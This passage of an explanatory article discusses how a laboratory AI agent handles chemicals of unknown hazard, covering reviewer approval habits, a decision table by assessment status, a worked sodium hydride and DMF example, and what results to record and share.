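Some safe work will still be lost, since the hypothetical test blocks 98 of the 980 safe compounds. Operators can reduce that number by retesting blocked compounds with a better test or having a person review them, but this creates a different problem.

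### Do people approve requests by habit?

If an agent asked a person about all 1,000 compounds, only one request in 50 would involve a real danger. A reviewer who approved every request would be right 98% of the time and would have little reason to read each one carefully.

In the AutoLabs tests, even an engineer who knew the robot well missed several errors. Those tests measured attention and expertise more than habit, but someone who approves by habit would presumably miss more.

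Using the invented numbers, suppose a review costs 5 and the reviewer approves every safe request for the full batch. Asking is then better than stopping only if the reviewer catches at least 78% of the dangerous compounds. If the reviewer approves everything, asking is worth −155, which is worse than running at once because the laboratory also pays for the review.

The agent should therefore ask less often and ask better questions. If it tests the 1,000 compounds first and sends only the blocked ones to a person, the reviewer gets 117 requests, of which 19 (about one in six) involve a real danger. Each request should give the missing fact, the worst plausible consequence and the safest alternative. The agent could also require the reviewer to enter a maximum temperature or batch size, which takes more thought than clicking "approve".

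Operators can also measure the problem by occasionally inserting a request they know is dangerous, with the equipment disabled. If reviewers approve many of these requests, the laboratory should stop counting their approval as a safeguard.

### From assessment status to action

The table combines these rules. It considers the worst plausible consequence as well as the assessment status, because a blank entry for skin irritation doesn't need the same response as one for explosion hazard.

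| Assessment status | Minor, reversible harm | Poisoning or lasting illness | Explosion, fire or runaway reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified | Apply the rule for the class | Apply the rule for the class, with containment | Block, unless the plan stays within a measured or official limit |
| Assessed and not classified, in this exact form | Proceed | Proceed with ordinary precautions | Proceed under the conditions that the assessment covers |
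| Sources conflict | Use the strictest class | Use the strictest class until a qualified person documents a different choice | Block and ask a qualified person |
| Not assessed | Proceed with basic protection | Treat as toxic and keep the compound contained | Screen the structure, make the smallest useful batch, and test before heating or scaling up |

The agent should also ask a person about an unassessed compound that might explode when the compound contains a structural alert or when no suitable test exists. When several hazards apply, the agent should take the strictest action. The table can cover pairs of chemicals as well as single substances if the laboratory counts a well-documented dangerous reaction as "classified".

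### The sodium hydride plan, line by line

The classified chemicals are the easiest part of the plan. Because of sodium hydride's H260 code, the agent must use dry equipment and block any step that adds water. Because of its H228 code, the agent must also keep the powder away from sparks and flames. DMF's H360 code, about fertility, matters for whoever empties the waste or repairs a leaking tube, so the "lasting illness" column requires containment and a warning on the waste bottle.

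Published accidents justify a status of "classified" for the combination of sodium hydride and DMF, and the worst plausible consequence is an explosion, so the agent should block the heating. It doesn't need to ask a person for an exception, because THF is usually a workable alternative and the person might approve the original plan out of habit. If the agent switches to THF, it would also have to lower the temperature, because THF boils at about 66 °C and can't be heated to 80 °C in an open flask.

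Changing the solvent provides no information about the intermediate, which remains "not assessed" for every hazard. The agent should treat it as toxic and keep it in closed equipment. It should also screen the structures of the intermediate and the sodium salt that forms in the flask for alerts. If it finds none, it can make a few milligrams at 25 °C. Before heating a larger batch, for example to 60 °C, it should test the whole reaction mixture in a calorimeter, because a test on the pure compound would miss the intermediate's reactions with the solvent and the sodium hydride.

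The by-products come under the US rule about unknown composition. Until someone identifies them, the laboratory has to treat the residue as hazardous.

### What to record and where it should go

A decision about an unassessed compound is only useful to the next experiment if the software records how it was made. An entry for the intermediate might look like this, again with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
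|---|---|
| Substance and form | Sodium salt of the intermediate, dry powder |
| Hazard and earlier status | Self-reactive, not assessed |
| Basis for the decision | No structural alert found, 2% chance of danger entered as a guess |
| Action | 20 milligrams at 25 °C, no heating before a test |
| Approval | None required |
| Result | 3-milligram sample released 180 joules per gram, starting at 140 °C |
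| New status | Assessed and not classified as self-reactive, confirmed by a named chemist |

The new status follows from the GHS rule that excludes substances releasing less than 300 joules per gram. The status applies only to the dry salt and this hazard, so the compound's toxicity is still "not assessed". The database should also keep the measurements, because a later agent would need them before making a larger batch. At 180 joules per gram, the salt could still heat itself by about 90 °C if no heat escaped.

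An uneventful run shouldn't change the status to "assessed and not classified". If the laboratory runs a reaction 20 times without trouble, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 15%. The software should store these runs separately, with their scale and temperature. It should also record refusals and the time reviewers spend on each request, because a long series of approvals, each made within a few seconds, would suggest that reviewers are approving out of habit.

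The appendix to the US standard recommends recording the date, amount, location and responsible person whenever a laboratory acquires, makes or disposes of a highly toxic or explosive material. An agent could keep the same record for every unassessed compound, since nobody yet knows which ones are highly toxic or explosive.

Default classes also need regular review. *Sharks and Swimmers*, from AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, explains that companies often set exposure bands for new drugs before most toxicity studies are complete, then revise them as data accumulate. An agent's database could automate these updates by linking each default to the plans that depend on it. If a test later showed that the intermediate decomposes at 70 °C, the software could suspend every plan that heats it.

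The laboratory should also share some results. According to ECHA's guide, workplace users who have new information about a substance's hazards must send it to their supplier. A new intermediate has no supplier, so the laboratory would have to publish the result or send it to a shared collection. The Pistoia Alliance's library accepts reports of hazardous reactions, but a test that found no hazard would not fit there.
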